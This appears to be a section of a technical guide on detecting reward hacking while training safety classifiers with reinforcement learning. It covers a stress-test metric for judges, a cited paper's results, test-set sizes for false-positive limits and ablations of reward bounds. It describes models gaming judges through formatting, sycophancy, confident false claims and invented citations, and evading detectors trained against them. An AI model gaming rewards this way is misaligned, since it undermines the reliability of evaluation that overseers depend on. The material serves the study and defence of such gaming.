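| Explanation contradicts the verdict | Earning credit for keywords or length | Remove that credit when a detector finds a contradiction |

An apparent sign of reward hacking can have a harmless cause. For example, scores can pile up at 0 and 1 after ordinary fine-tuning, so it is worth reading some of the outputs before changing the reward.

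### Stress-testing the evaluator

If a language model judges the explanations, a higher score may only mean that the classifier has learned what the judge likes. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, published in the Findings of ACL 2026, propose a way to separate real improvement from this kind of gaming. Their program makes five versions of an output that change only the format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers. It makes five more that paraphrase or condense the content and keep the format. The judge scores them all, and the program calculates

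G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content + ε)

where each Δ is the average drop in score and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The test flags an output when G is above 0.6, meaning that the score depends mostly on format.

In one published example of a good summary, the drops were 0.08 for format and 0.15 for content, so G is 0.35. In an example of gaming, the drops were 0.31 for format and −0.12 for content, which is negative because changing the content raised the score. G is then 1.63, although the paper describes it as lying between 0 and 1. A larger rise in the score could make G negative and hide the exploit, so a program must handle such cases separately.

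A faithful paraphrase is also a poor test of content, since a good judge should give it nearly the same score. A better test of a classifier's explanation changes something that should affect the score, such as the policy it cites. Suppose a judge gives an explanation 0.90, the same text without headings 0.50, and a version that cites an irrelevant policy 0.85. Removing the headings lowers the score by 0.40 and changing the policy lowers it by 0.05, so G is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or about 0.89.

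Akter and colleagues tested the method on 1,200 pairs of responses labelled by three people. The responses came from models trained on summarisation, instruction following, refusals and long answers with citations, and about 17% of them involved gaming. The full system combines the stress test with a detector for invalid reasoning and one that tracks the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores. The abstract reports a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6% for the full system, but those are also the figures for summarisation with GPT-4 as the judge. Several other tables give 71.7% and 75.2% overall. Roughly a quarter of the system's flags were wrong by either precision figure.

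The stress test made a modest contribution, since removing it lowered F1 from 0.734 to 0.694. It also misses exploits that do not depend on format, as the recall figures show:

| Kind of gaming | Stress test alone | Correlation alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 76.4% | 48.2% | 79.1% |
| Confident false claims | 14.2% | 69.8% | 72.3% |
| Agreeing with the user regardless | 11.7% | 67.1% | 70.8% |
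| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% | 74.6% |

The correlation detector catches most of the remaining cases, but a team has to keep collecting human scores to update the correlation. The published procedure makes human review optional after the first five checkpoints. In one summarisation experiment, the correlation fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints, and the detector raised an alarm at the fourth.

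Akter and colleagues also report 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on 2,156 episodes from games and simulated robots. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same figures for a set of six other detectors, so they are little evidence of how well the stress test works. All the language-model results assume that the judge stays fixed during training. The test's precision fell to 65.9% when models were trained to evade it.

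The same approach works on verdicts, without a judge. To test whether the classifier relies on the link rule, a team can remove the links from fraudulent messages and add links to harmless ones. If the classifier applies the fraud policy, most of its verdicts should stay the same.

### How many test items a limit needs

Suppose a classifier raises 10 false alarms on 1,000 harmless items. Its measured false positive rate is 1%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.5% to 1.8%, so the set is too small to tell whether the classifier meets a 1% limit.

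Confirming the limit with 95% confidence requires a count low enough that a classifier with a true rate of 1% would have at most a 5% chance of doing as well. The table gives the largest such count and the chance that a classifier with a true rate of 0.5% would pass.

| Harmless items | Most false alarms allowed | Chance of passing at a true rate of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% |
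| 3,000 | 20 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 83 | almost 100% |

With 1,000 test items, a classifier that is twice as good as required would still fail the check more often than not. This assumes that the items are independent, and a thousand variations on 50 templates contain much less information than a thousand independent items.

Harm categories with few test items have the same problem. A classifier with 55% recall on weapons items would catch all five items in a five-item test set about 5% of the time. Verma reports a comparison in which the ranking changed when the sample grew from 36 to 500.

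Picking the checkpoint with the best test result makes the error worse. If the true false positive rate is 1.5%, a single test on 1,000 harmless items has about a 12% chance of showing 10 or fewer false alarms. The best of five independent tests has about a 47% chance. Checkpoints from one run share many of their mistakes, so the real chance is lower, but the final test should still use items that weren't used to choose the checkpoint.

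Two classifiers are easier to compare if both judge the same items. Suppose one raises 10 false alarms and the other 20, and 8 of these are on the same items. They then disagree on 14 items, and the first is right on 12 of them. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen only 1.3% of the time. With separate test sets, 10 false alarms against 20 would be borderline evidence of a difference.

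### Isolating the effect of a bound

A classifier can pass every check above without the floor or ceiling having helped. To measure the effect of a bound, a team has to train several versions from the same starting model, on the same data and for the same number of steps, and change only the bound. For an explanation score r with a ceiling of 1, the versions could be:

| Version | Reward for the explanation |
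|---|---|
| Original | min(r, 1) |
| Bound removed | r |
| Bound tightened | min(r, 0.6) |
| Form changed | a sigmoid of r, which also stays below 1 |
| Rescaled control | r multiplied by a constant |

The control is needed because removing a ceiling also makes the updates larger if GRPO does not divide by the group's standard deviation. The team chooses the constant so that typical updates are the same size as in the original version. If the control does as well as the original, the ceiling helped only by keeping updates small. If GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, the constant cancels and the control is unnecessary.

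The team should judge all versions on a metric that the reward never used, such as recall at a 1% false positive rate on human-labelled items from a new source. Using the same false positive rate for every version is especially important when testing floors, because a floor can move the flagging threshold. One version may then flag fewer items without being worse at separating harmful items from harmless ones.

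If removing the ceiling raises the training reward but lowers recall on the new source, the ceiling was probably preventing reward hacking. If tightening the ceiling raises recall, the original ceiling was too loose. If a sigmoid reward beats the original reward, that would suggest that the shape of the reward matters as well as its limit. If all versions perform alike, the team should check how often rollouts reached the ceiling, since a ceiling that almost none of them reach can have little effect.

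Each version also needs several runs, because recall varies with the random seed. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is two points. With one run per version, the difference between two versions has a standard error of 2.8 points. Five runs of each reduce it to 1.3, which is still too large to detect a gain of one point.
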